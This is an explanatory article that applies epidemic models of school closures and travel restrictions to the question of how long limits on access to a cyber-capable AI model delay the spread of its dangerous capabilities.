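# Delayed epidemic peaks as a model for delaying the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

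## Outbreak closures and limits on access to AI models

A short closure at the very start of an epidemic tends to postpone the epidemic without making it much smaller. Epidemiologists explain this with a simple model of how the number of people who can still catch a disease falls as it spreads. The same reasoning may apply to limits on access to AI models. Some models now have dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause serious harm if misused. A developer can hold such a model back, but other developers are usually working towards the same capabilities.

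The influenza pandemic of 2009 began that spring, when a new strain of the H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. American schools began to close in the last week of April, sometimes after a single case. The school district in Fort Worth, Texas, shut all 144 of its schools after one confirmed and three suspected infections. *Variability in school closure decisions in response to 2009 H1N1* (Klaiman, Kraemer and Stoto, 2011) puts the national total at more than 726 schools and 368,282 students. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first advised schools with a case to close for a week, then for two weeks, and on 5 May said that closure was generally unnecessary. The virus came back in the autumn, and about 350 schools were shut in the last week of October, many of them apparently because so many pupils were absent.

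Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) explain in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that when a school reopened after an early closure and somebody brought the virus back in, almost everyone there could still catch it. The epidemic that followed was therefore likely to be nearly as large as the one the closure had put off. This is an inference from the number of people still at risk, since nobody could observe the same school over the same spring without a closure. The closures did provide time to prepare and to learn about the disease.

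In April 2026 Anthropic took a similar approach by limiting access to its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs, including every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits for many of them. Anthropic gave access only to a group of launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

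Competing models were not far behind. That April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the latter from the competing developer OpenAI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best freely downloadable models trailed the leading restricted ones by four to seven months.

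### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and gives the rates of movement between them. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model has three groups. S is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, I is the share that has it and can pass it on, and R is the share that has recovered and is immune. The three shares always add up to 1. Three equations describe how they change over time:

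dS/dt = −βIS

dI/dt = βIS − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a group grows or shrinks. Infections spread when infected people meet susceptible people, so the number of new infections is proportional to I times S. The factor β (beta) is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. The factor γ (gamma) is the rate of recovery. If people stay infectious for four days on average, γ is one quarter per day. Nobody enters the susceptible group, so S can only fall. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is not true of any real town or school.

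An infected person passes the disease on at rate β for an average of 1/γ days. At the outset, then, each case produces

R0 = β/γ

further cases. This is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. With β at one half per day and γ at one quarter, R0 is 2. As the disease spreads, a growing share of an infected person's contacts are with people who have already had it, and the average falls to the effective reproduction number, R0 × S.

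The turning point of the epidemic follows from the second equation. Taking out the common factor gives

dI/dt = γI(R0 × S − 1)

and since γ and I are positive, only the bracket decides whether infections rise or fall. They rise while S is above 1/R0, they peak when S has fallen to exactly 1/R0, and after that they decline, because each case now produces less than one new case. With R0 at 2, this happens once half the population has caught the disease.

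Many people still catch the disease after the turning point. About 15% of the population is infectious then, the highest share at any time, and these people keep infecting others as the numbers fall. By the end, about 80% have had the disease. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, this final share, A, solves the equation A = 1 − e^(−R0 × A). The equation doesn't depend on the start date, so an epidemic that starts in September ends up as large as one that starts in May if R0 and the susceptible population are the same. A closure at the first case, when S is still close to 1, therefore mostly delays the epidemic.

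### Peak, attack rate and delay

The peak is when the most people are infected at once. Its height matters to hospitals because it determines the largest number of patients they face at the same time. The attack rate, or final size, is the share of the population infected over the whole epidemic (80% in the example above). Delay is how much later infections happen than they would have without the intervention. Di Lauro and colleagues measure it by the average date of infection.

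One of these measures can change without the others changing. *Swine-Origin Influenza A Outbreak 2009 at Shinshu University, Japan* gives figures for schoolchildren in two districts 70 kilometres apart. Cases peaked at the same times in both districts, in November and December 2009, but 48.1% of the children fell ill in one and 33.8% in the other. Conversely, a closure can shift the dates of an outbreak with little change in the attack rate.

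The benefit of delaying an epidemic's peak is less obvious than the benefit of lowering it or reducing infections, as Di Lauro and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that delay gives doctors time to learn how to treat a new disease, hospitals time to add capacity and health departments time to set up contact tracing. A person who falls ill in month six may therefore fare better than one who falls ill in month one, or may avoid infection altogether. If none of that preparation happens, the delay is worth much less.

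### Staged access and the routes around it

Staged access means giving a model first to selected users and widening access in steps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group so that the developer can watch for problems while the system is still easy to update or withdraw. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the interval between steps as a time for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, and cites OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Anthropic moved faster, opening a model of the Mythos class to the public, with added safeguards, in June 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In October it set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, while the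 safeguards on its general models kept blocking most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Limits on access to an AI model depend on a controlled platform, a hosted service through which the developer decides who may use the model and for what. Users send requests to computers the developer controls and never hold the model itself, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these three powers in its summary of earlier work on such arrangements.

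A developer that releases a model with open weights gives up those powers. Anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. AISI stresses that the developer cannot regain those powers, because it cannot recall a copy. The institute also sees benefits in open weights, including privacy, lower cost and some kinds of safety research that need access to the parameters.

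An outside channel is any route to an infection or a capability that the restriction does not cover. Osaka had one in 2009. The prefecture's governor closed all 270 high schools and 526 junior high schools from 18 to 24 May, and Kawaguchi, Miyazono and colleagues (2009), in *Influenza (H1N1) 2009 Outbreak and School Closure, Osaka Prefecture, Japan*, report that new cases fell from 30 on 17 May to none by 25 May. Shiino, Okabe and colleagues (2010), in *Molecular Evolutionary Analysis of the Influenza A(H1N1)pdm, May–September, 2009*, later compared virus genomes from across the country. They found that the strain behind the Osaka outbreak had died out. The closure had worked on that outbreak, but travellers brought in other strains. The Japanese samples went back to about 28 separate arrivals from abroad, and several of those lineages appear to have spread nationwide over the summer. School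 closures in the United States left a local channel open. Klaiman and colleagues describe children gathering in shopping malls and libraries while their schools were shut.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a longer list of outside channels for AI models. A group that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away might develop the capability itself, steal the model, obtain a leaked copy, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor to release something comparable. It might also train its own model on the restricted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Leakage is the flow through all such channels while a restriction is in force, and it can begin early. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI offered a hosted version, before the company had released them.

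A substitute is another model or tool good enough to supply the restricted capability for a given purpose. Commey notes that a model may replace a restricted one for discovering flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a Chinese open-weight model. The developer says it removed hacking data before releasing the weights and that the model rivals the top American models on coding. If both claims are true, programmers can use it in place of the top American models, but attackers may not be able to.

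### Who, or only when

Restricting an AI model may change who ends up with a dangerous capability, or only when they get it. One way to tell is to compare two histories that differ only in whether the developer restricts its model, listing the people and organisations able to use the capability in each at a later date, such as two years on. If the lists match, restriction changed only the timing. If some would-be attackers appear on only one list, restriction changed who holds the capability, at least up to that date. In epidemic terms, the comparison of lists corresponds to the attack rate, and the time the lists take to match corresponds to the delay.

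How much a restriction delays access should depend on how much the capability leaks through outside channels. With no leakage, the developer decides who gets the capability and when. With heavy leakage, most people who want it have it before the official release, so the release date makes little difference to them. Most real cases presumably lie in between, and leakage may reach some people more than others. Commey's central point is that withholding delays only those who lack another route. A state agency may have several other routes while the volunteer who maintains a small software library has none, in which case the restriction delays the defender longer than the attacker.

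The delay would still have some value if the lists matched. Anthropic expects the capabilities of Mythos Preview to spread, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it also hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Both are possible if defenders use the delay to make lasting repairs, because attackers would then find fewer flaws to exploit when they got the same tool. Whether that happens depends on how fast defenders work, which the number of holders doesn't measure.

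### Kinds of evidence

The epidemic result follows mathematically from the SIR equations, so the doubts concern their assumptions, especially whether they carry over to software. Simulations with more realistic populations drop some of these assumptions and add others. Klaiman and colleagues found that modelling studies disagreed about school closure largely because they made different assumptions about the disease and about what children do when schools are closed. Records of real closures avoid that problem, but schools rarely close while everything else stays the same. During Osaka's outbreak, doctors prescribed antiviral drugs to almost all students with a confirmed infection, families of the sick stayed at home, and a national campaign urged people to wear masks. The closure probably helped, but the case counts don't show how much it contributed.

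For AI, formal models such as Commey's calculate what would follow if attackers and defenders acquired substitutes at assumed rates. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions. Each comes out best for some choice of inputs, so the model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy. Measured gaps between restricted and open-weight models are stronger evidence. AISI gave both kinds of model the same 70 hacking tasks and compared the scores. However, a high score doesn't show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended network, and AISI warns against extending its results beyond cybersecurity. Past staged releases are the most direct evidence but also the weakest, because there are few cases, much of the reporting comes from the developers themselves, and no one can observe what would have happened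 if the same model had gone to everyone on the first day.

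## What a temporary closure does in a simple epidemic model

The SIR equations give the attack rate for any R0. They also show how much a temporary closure can reduce that rate and how long it can delay the epidemic.

### The attack rate without a closure

Dividing the first SIR equation by the third removes time and the number of infected people from the calculation:

dS/dR = −(β/γ)S = −R0 × S

A quantity that falls in proportion to its own size falls exponentially. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, then at every later moment

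S = e^(−R0 × R)

When the epidemic is over, nobody is infectious any more, so the recovered share equals the attack rate, written here as z instead of A, and the susceptible share is 1 − z. This gives the equation stated earlier, known as the final-size relation:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

The same equation can also be explained in terms of probability. By the end of the epidemic, a share z of the population has had the disease, and each of those people made R0 contacts that could pass it on. The average person therefore received R0 × z such contacts. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0 × z), which is also the share of people who escaped infection.

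Since z appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. With R0 at 2.5 and a first guess of 1, the results are 0.918, 0.899, 0.894 and 0.893, where they settle, so about 89% of the population catches the disease.

The relation needs fewer assumptions than the SIR model does. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that it holds even when infectiousness changes over the course of an illness. It also holds with superspreading, in which a few people cause most of the infections. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) show in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* that if everyone is equally susceptible, the attack rate of an established epidemic depends only on the average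 number of people each case infects.

Roberts and colleagues also explain why blocking a contact often prevents nothing. At an R0 of 2.5, the average person receives about 2.2 infectious contacts over the epidemic. Only the first infects them, so someone who avoids it may well catch the disease from the next. Roberts and colleagues call this overdetermination and give a formula for its effect. If one newly infected person isolates perfectly early in the epidemic, they avoid infecting an average of 2.5 others, who would have infected more people. Yet at this R0, the formula shows that the isolation prevents only about 0.37 expected infections by the end of the epidemic, because other cases infect most of the same people.

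### The overshoot

The share of people who have caught the disease by the turning point, 1 − 1/R0, is called the herd immunity threshold. When R0 is 2.5, the threshold is 60% and the attack rate is 89%, so another 29% of the population catches the disease after the turning point. Epidemiologists call this the overshoot.

The overshoot comes from the people who are infectious at the peak. S is then 0.40, and the exponential formula above gives R as 0.37, which leaves 23% of the population infectious. If they all stopped infecting others that day, the epidemic would end with 60% of the population having been infected. A temporary closure can't lower the total below 60% in this model, because if the closure ends with fewer people immune, the disease can grow again.

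Nguyen and colleagues proved that the overshoot has an upper limit. They wrote it as the susceptible share at the peak minus the susceptible share at the end, or 1/R0 − S∞. The final-size relation allows R0 to be replaced by an expression in S∞, which turns the overshoot into a function of one variable:

overshoot = (S∞ − 1)/ln(S∞) − S∞

Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum of 0.2984, at an R0 of about 2.151. The value is lower for less infectious diseases because they infect fewer people altogether, and lower for more infectious ones because they have already infected most people by the peak and have few left to infect afterwards. The example with R0 at 2.5 is close to the maximum.

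Nguyen and colleagues compared the result with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where the disease spread with few controls. They took R0 to be about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, and antibody surveys gave 30%. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because overshoot is the difference between the share of people infected by the end and by the peak, and the model overestimated both. It predicts 57% by the peak and 86% by the end, while the surveys gave about 36% and 66%, roughly 20 points lower in each case.

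### The same closure at different times

Di Lauro and colleagues asked how much the starting date of a closure matters when its strength and length are fixed. They set R0 at 2.5 and simulated a closure that blocks 80% of transmission for two infectious periods (eight days for a disease with a four-day infectious period), after which contacts return to normal. They started the closure once the share of people ever infected passed a threshold, and varied that threshold between simulations.

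Their paper presents the results as graphs. Solving the same equations for four starting points gives these figures:

| Share infected when the closure starts | Attack rate | Peak share infectious at once | Delay of the average infection (infectious periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure | 89% | 23% | none |
| Close to 0% | 89% | 23% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 87% | 18% | 2.5 |
| 22% | 84% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 57% | 76% | 23% | 0.4 |

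The earliest closure delays the epidemic the longest but changes little else about it. During the closure, each case produces only half a new case on average, but so few people are infectious that the closure prevents few transmissions. After reopening, infections climb back to their earlier level and the epidemic runs its usual course.

Starting the closure when 22% of the population has had the disease nearly halves the peak. About 12% of the population is infectious at that point. The closure brings that share down, and when contacts resume it rises to about 12% again before falling for good. Di Lauro and colleagues found that the peak is always lowest when the rises before and after the closure reach the same height. Starting earlier makes the second rise higher because more people are still susceptible, while starting later lets the first rise go higher.

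The attack rate falls most when the closure starts just before the epidemic would have peaked. More people are infectious then than at any other time, so the same 80% cut blocks the most transmission. By the end of the closure the susceptible share is below 40%, and infections keep declining after the reopening. The closure does little to lower the peak, because infections have almost reached it when the closure starts. Even with this timing, the closure prevents only 13 of the 29 percentage points of overshoot, because it is short and a fifth of transmission continues.

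Other models give the same order. Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, derived an approximate formula for the start that minimises the attack rate. With time in infectious periods, the susceptible share at that start is

S = 1/R0 + c' × D × (R0 − ln R0 − 1)/(2R0)

where D is the length of the closure and c' is the share of transmission that continues during it. For a very short closure the second term disappears, and the best start is exactly at the herd immunity threshold. A longer or leakier closure should start somewhat sooner. For the closure that Di Lauro and colleagues studied, the formula recommends starting when about 55% have had the disease, close to the last row of the table.

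Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026), in *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, compared the aims of lowering the peak and lowering the attack rate for a milder disease, with an R0 of 1.8, and a closure that blocks 30% of transmission for four infectious periods. The peak was lowest when the closure started with 88% of people still susceptible, and the attack rate was lowest when it started at 70%. The earlier start raised the attack rate only from 63% to 66%, while the later start nearly doubled the peak. Lowering the peak seems the better aim in that example, though Rozán and colleagues note that other settings could change the balance.

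Timing a closure well is hard in practice. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) models a COVID-like disease with an R0 of 3 and a two-week infectious period. A well-timed 28-day closure cut the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. Starting a week late removed nearly all of the benefit, because infections were growing almost exponentially at the best starting point. Starting a week early removed less of the benefit and left time to correct the mistake before the larger peak arrived. Health officials rarely know what share of the population has been infected, so they have a reason to close early even when the aim is a lower peak.

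Di Lauro and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone mixes with everyone. They simulated 100 populations, each a chain of nine communities, with most transmission inside a community and a little between neighbours. Closing each community according to its own infections worked much better than closing all nine on the same day, when some had finished their epidemics and others had not begun. In one of these populations, well-timed local closures cut the attack rate from 75% to 63%. The delay, however, depended mainly on the closure date in the community where the disease first appeared. Early closures elsewhere added little delay unless those communities could also keep travellers from bringing the disease in.

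### How long the delay lasts

Di Lauro and colleagues describe the delay from a very early closure as somewhat longer than the closure itself. The early growth rates allow a more exact estimate. While nearly everyone is susceptible, each case infects R0 others over one infectious period and then recovers, so infections grow at a rate of R0 − 1 per infectious period. A closure that blocks a share c of transmission lowers this rate by c × R0, to (1 − c)R0 − 1.

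If the closure lasts D periods, the logarithm of the number infected is D × c × R0 lower at reopening than it would otherwise have been. Growth then resumes at R0 − 1, and the time needed to make up the shortfall at that rate is the delay:

delay = D × c × R0/(R0 − 1)

For the closure in the table, the delay is 2 × 0.8 × 2.5/1.5, or 2.67 infectious periods. The closure itself lasts two of those periods, during which infections fall to 37% of their starting level. Infections then take the remaining 0.67 periods to climb back to that starting level. If people are infectious for four days, an eight-day closure delays the epidemic by almost 11 days.

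The delay is longer than the closure only if infections fall during the closure. That requires (1 − c)R0 to be below 1, so c must be above 60% when R0 is 2.5. A weaker closure only slows the growth in infections, and the delay is then shorter than the closure.

School closures probably belong in the weaker group, since adults go on meeting and children may meet somewhere else. The following extension is this reference's own arithmetic, with assumed shares that don't come from any study. Suppose that the closure reaches only the places where 40% of transmission happens, and blocks 80% of it there. Suppose also that half of the blocked contacts move to places that stay open. The share of all transmission that the closure really prevents is

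c = 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

and the delay is 2 × 0.16 × 2.5/1.5, or about 0.53 infectious periods. The same eight days of closure now buy about two days. Limited coverage does more of the damage here. It reduces the delay from 2.67 periods to 1.07, and displacement then halves what is left. Each case still infects 2.1 others during the closure, compared with 2.5 before it.

The calculation assumes that a contact in a shopping mall passes on the disease as easily as the classroom contact it replaced, and that the population mixes evenly. It also leaves out infections arriving from outside, which can shorten the delay further. Under these assumptions, the delay is proportional to c, so a closure that prevents half as much transmission produces half the delay.

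### Resurgence after a strict closure

It might seem that a stricter closure must be better. It does buy more delay, but it also leaves fewer people immune on the day it ends. Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2022), in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, derived an exact formula for the second wave that follows if the closure ends before herd immunity:

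height of second peak = height of uncontrolled peak − c × (share who recover during the closure)

When a very strict closure begins at the first case, c is close to 1, but hardly anyone recovers during the closure because hardly anyone is ill. The product is therefore close to zero, and the second wave is almost as high as an uncontrolled epidemic. The formula reproduces the second row of the table.

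Fujiwara and colleagues looked for the closure that would give the lowest peak for a disease with an R0 of 2, if officials could choose when it started and ended. Under the best closure, each case still infected about 1.23 others initially. Infections grew at first, but slowly enough to keep the first peak low, and they left enough people immune to limit the second. Closures that made infections fall immediately led to higher peaks, even with the best start and end dates.

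Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, worked out the corresponding strength for minimising the attack rate. Their closure starts at the beginning of the epidemic and stays in force until very few people are infectious. The ideal is for the epidemic under closure to burn out exactly at the herd immunity threshold, so that it can't restart afterwards. Putting that condition into the final-size relation gives

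c = 1 − ln(R0)/(R0 − 1)

With R0 at 2.5, the closure should block 39% of transmission, which gives an attack rate of 60%. Blocking 80% for the same length of time would look far more successful during the closure, but almost the whole population would still be susceptible when it ended. Unless the disease had disappeared by then, a second epidemic would bring the attack rate back up to nearly 89%, so the stricter closure would cost more and prevent far fewer infections.

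Fujiwara and colleagues proved that in the SIR model a single closure still always lowers the attack rate compared with no closure, though sometimes only slightly. A practical drawback of the moderate closure is its length. In one set of simulations by Kollepara and colleagues, it lasted 50 infectious periods, or more than six months for a disease with a four-day infectious period. Most of the population also still catches the disease, so a moderate closure would be a poor choice if a vaccine were on the way.

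### When a closure does more than delay

In this model, a closure delays an epidemic without reducing it when the closure is early and temporary and nothing better ever becomes available. Changing any of these conditions can change the result.

Measures that stay in place until the last case has recovered lower the attack rate, however early they begin. Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011) modelled influenza with an R0 of 1.8 in *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*. Permanently blocking a third of transmission lowers R0 to 1.2, and by the final-size relation the attack rate falls from 73% to about 31%. Starting in the first week or the fifth made little difference, because so few people had caught the disease by then. Repeated closures can have a similar effect. In the simulations in *When should lockdown be implemented?*, the policy with the lowest burden of disease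 when no vaccine was available moved between partial and full lockdown and never fully reopened.

Delaying an epidemic can reduce its total harm if a vaccine or a better treatment arrives in the meantime. The closure in the table leaves the final total almost unchanged, but on any given date shortly after reopening, about one fifty-fifth as many people are infectious as without the closure. A vaccine that arrives then can still benefit most people. Di Lauro and colleagues therefore recommend closing early when better tools are expected, and otherwise waiting until a closure can lower the peak or the attack rate.

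The delay has to last until the vaccine arrives. Hollingsworth and colleagues considered a vaccine that takes six months and a closure limited to 12 weeks, the longest mentioned in the American pandemic plan. By the delay formula, with their R0, a 12-week closure that blocks a third of transmission delays the peak by nine weeks. Their uncontrolled epidemic peaks roughly two months after the first case, so the delayed one would peak at about four months, well before the vaccine arrives. They concluded that a time-limited closure of this kind should start several weeks into the epidemic rather than at the beginning.

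A strict early closure may also eliminate the disease. The SIR equations can't represent this, because they treat the infected share as a continuous quantity that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In a real outbreak the number of infected people is a whole number, and it falls to zero if the last cases infect nobody. Kollepara and colleagues cite Australia, New Zealand and Singapore as places that eliminated COVID-19 before reaching herd immunity. *Economics and Epidemics* (2026) simulates a severe two-month lockdown in the United States followed by full reopening, and the long-run outcome depends critically on whether the model allows the virus to die out. Even after elimination the population remains susceptible, so an infected arrival can start the epidemic again.

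The model also assumes that, apart from the closure, people behave the same way throughout. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* notes that the usual derivation of the attack rate fails if people become more careful as cases rise. That caution can remove the overshoot without any closure. In *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases*, a simulated epidemic with an R0 of 2 ended at an attack rate of 50%, exactly the herd immunity threshold, when enough people took effective precautions in response to risk, compared with 80% in the plain SIR model. Where people already react this strongly, a well-timed closure would prevent little overshoot, and the SIR model will overstate the closure's benefit.

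## How infections from outside limit the delay

A closure inside a country can only slow an epidemic that has already arrived. Governments also try to keep the first cases out by restricting travel from places where the disease is spreading. Most studies find that this delays an epidemic by days or weeks. Infections abroad keep rising while the restriction is in force, and some travellers arrive by routes it doesn't cover.

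### The delay from a cut in arrivals

Suppose that infections at the source grow exponentially and that infected people there travel at a steady rate. The number of infected people who arrive per day is then

arrivals = m × e^(t/τ)

where m is the number on the first day and t is the time since then. The growth timescale τ (tau) is the time in which infections multiply by e, or about 2.7. Infections double in 0.69τ, so with τ at five days they double every three and a half days.

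A restriction that stops a fraction a of these travellers leaves a share 1 − a of the arrivals. It doesn't change the growth at the source, so arrivals still reach every level they would have reached without it, only later. The delay is the time in which growth makes up for the cut:

e^(delay/τ) = 1/(1 − a)

delay = τ × ln(1/(1 − a))

Scalia Tomba and Wallinga published this explanation for the weak effect of border controls in 2008.

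| Cut in infected arrivals | Delay | Delay if τ is five days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9τ | 5 days |
| 80% | 1.6τ | 8 days |
| 95% | 3.0τ | 15 days |
| 99% | 4.6τ | 23 days |

Each tenfold reduction in arrivals adds the same delay, 2.3τ. A government that has stopped 90% of travellers must stop nine tenths of the remainder to gain as much time again. *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) lists Scalia Tomba and Wallinga's results as delays of 11.5, 23 and 35 days for cuts of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, which correspond to a τ of five days.

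Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) give a similar example in *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza*. If each case infects two others every three days, new cases multiply 128-fold in 21 days. A city that let only one in 128 travellers leave would, after those 21 days, export as many infections as it would have at the start without any restriction.

The formula holds only if the restriction begins before infected people have arrived and lasts at least as long as the delay. The delay also depends strongly on the growth rate at the source. In the SIR model, τ is the infectious period divided by R0 − 1. For a disease with a four-day infectious period, lowering R0 at the source from 2.5 to 1.5 triples τ from 2.7 to 8 days, so the same travel cut produces a delay three times as long.

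*Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Wood, Zamani and colleagues, 2007) simulated an outbreak spreading from Sydney to Melbourne. With an R0 of 1.5, an immediate 99% cut in travel lengthened the median gap between the two cities' outbreaks from 22 to 52 days. In the fastest-growing epidemic considered, restrictions might add only three days.

### A channel that the restriction can't reach

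So far the restriction has covered every route. The next step, which adds an uncontrolled one, is this reference's own derivation. Suppose that an outside channel carries a share u of infected arrivals, and that the restriction stops a fraction a of the rest. The share that still arrives is u + (1 − u)(1 − a), so

delay = τ × ln(1/(u + (1 − u)(1 − a)))

If the restriction stops everyone it covers, a is 1 and the delay reaches its upper limit:

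longest possible delay = τ × ln(1/u)

With u at 20%, the limit is 1.6τ, or eight days if τ is five days. Stopping 90% of the controlled traffic gives a delay of 1.3τ. Stopping 99% adds only another 0.3τ, compared with 2.3τ if there were no outside channel. Displacement lowers the limit further. If a quarter of the people turned away come by the outside channel instead, that channel carries 40% of the original arrivals, and closing the other routes completely gives a delay of only 0.9τ.

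Chong and Zee (2012), in *Modeling the impact of air, sea, and land travel restrictions*, provide a good test. They simulated the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, with travellers from 44 countries arriving by three kinds of transport. The restrictions began the day after the first case in the world. These are their median arrival dates, counted from that first case:

| Restriction | First infected arrival | Hundredth infected arrival |
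|---|---|---|
| None | day 55 | day 90 |
| Air, 90% | day 62 | day 99 |
| Air, 99% | day 61 | day 99 |
| Air and land, 99% | day 68 | day 107 |
| All routes, 90% | day 94 | day 114 |
| All routes, 99% | day 117 | day 138 |

Tightening the air travel restriction from 90% to 99% added no delay while land and sea routes stayed open. When all routes were restricted, the same tightening delayed the hundredth arrival by another 24 days.

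The formula closely fits the dates of the hundredth arrival. The 99% cut on all routes delays it by 48 days and the 90% cut by 24, exactly the two-to-one ratio the formula predicts, and τ works out to about ten days in both cases. With that τ, the nine-day delay from restricting air travel alone implies that land and sea carried roughly 40% of the early infected arrivals. The formula fits the first arrival less well, probably because that date depends on a single traveller and so varies more by chance.

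In reality, u can change during an epidemic. Air travel brought most of the simulated cases to Hong Kong in the first six months. Once the virus was spreading in mainland China, cases arriving by land increased exponentially. Land travel was the main route in November, so a restriction aimed at air travel in May could have missed it.

### Estimates for influenza

Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, studied the same pandemic worldwide. Their model divided 220 countries into 3,362 areas, linked them by airline routes and commuting, and simulated infections in each area day by day. They compared a million simulated pandemics with the dates on which countries recorded their first cases, and set the R0 to 1.75, which gave the best match.

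Air travel to and from Mexico fell by about 40% in May 2009, partly because governments restricted it and partly because people chose not to travel. In the simulations, this fall delayed the first case in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90% cut starting on 25 April, the day after the international alert, delayed it by about two weeks, even though Bajardi and colleagues assumed that the cut stayed in place. Starting the cut six weeks before the alert still delayed the first case by less than 20 days.

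For a τ of five days, the formula gives delays of 2.6 days for a 40% cut and 11.5 days for a 90% cut, close to both results. The simulated delays were longer in countries that the virus reached while health measures were slowing its growth in Mexico.

Cooper and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion before the pandemic, with a model of 105 cities fitted to the influenza pandemic of 1968–69. For a strain whose R0 peaks at 3 in winter, in a population without immunity, Mateus and colleagues list the model's median delays as 16, 30 and 48 days for cuts in air travel of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in travel adds a nearly equal delay, as expected if delay grows with the logarithm of the reduction. Across the model's main scenarios, even a 99.9% cut delayed most cities' epidemics by no more than four months. The model included only flights between major airports, so infection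 could not spread between cities by any other route.

*Controlling Pandemic Flu* (Epstein, Goedecke and colleagues, 2007) found that the delay depended heavily on where the pandemic began. It simulated cutting air travel to and from each city by 95% once the city had recorded 1,000 cases. If the pandemic began in Hong Kong in January, the first infected traveller reached the United States after 31 days instead of 18. If it began in London, the restriction made no difference. Infected travellers from London arrived after five or six days on average, probably before the city had enough cases to trigger the restriction.

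Mateus and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of travel restrictions and influenza, 19 of them based on models. International restrictions caused delays of a few days to four months, and travel restrictions reduced new cases by less than 3%. A later review, *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* (Ryu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), found nine simulation studies of travel restrictions but only one based on records of real illness. In that study, influenza deaths in the United States peaked two weeks later than usual in the winter after the attacks of September 2001, when international flights had fallen by 27%. The formula gives a delay of less than two days for a cut of that size. But domestic flights had also stopped for a time, and a single season can be late for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that small cuts cause longer delays than the models predict.

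### Estimates from COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, on 23 January 2020, China stopped travel from Wuhan. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used a later version of Bajardi and colleagues' model and estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by about three days. Infected travellers had already carried the virus to other Chinese cities.

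The ban had more effect abroad. It reduced the cases other countries imported from mainland China by 77% in early February, but imported cases rose again within weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. Before the ban, about 14% of these cases came from cities other than Wuhan. Infections were doubling every 4.2 days, which makes τ about six days. With the other cities as the outside channel, the longest possible delay is about 12 days, which roughly agrees with the simulated rebound.

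Chinazzi and colleagues also simulated restrictions on travel to and from the whole of mainland China. With travel cut by 90% and no other measures, other countries would still have detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. Also reducing transmission by a quarter lowered that to five a day. Slower growth at the source helped by lengthening τ, as the formula suggests.

*Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (Yang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) compared 165 countries and found a longer delay. The first peak came 36 days later on average (95% confidence interval 10 to 61 days) in countries that introduced travel controls before their first case than in those that acted afterwards. For a τ of six days, a border restriction alone would have to stop more than 99% of infected arrivals to produce a 36-day delay. Some countries may have come close,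 since about two thirds had closed their borders completely by early April. There was still a delay after adjusting for population density and local health measures. However, countries that acted early at the border may also have differed in other ways, such as how quickly people changed their behaviour, and the comparison can't fully account for these differences.

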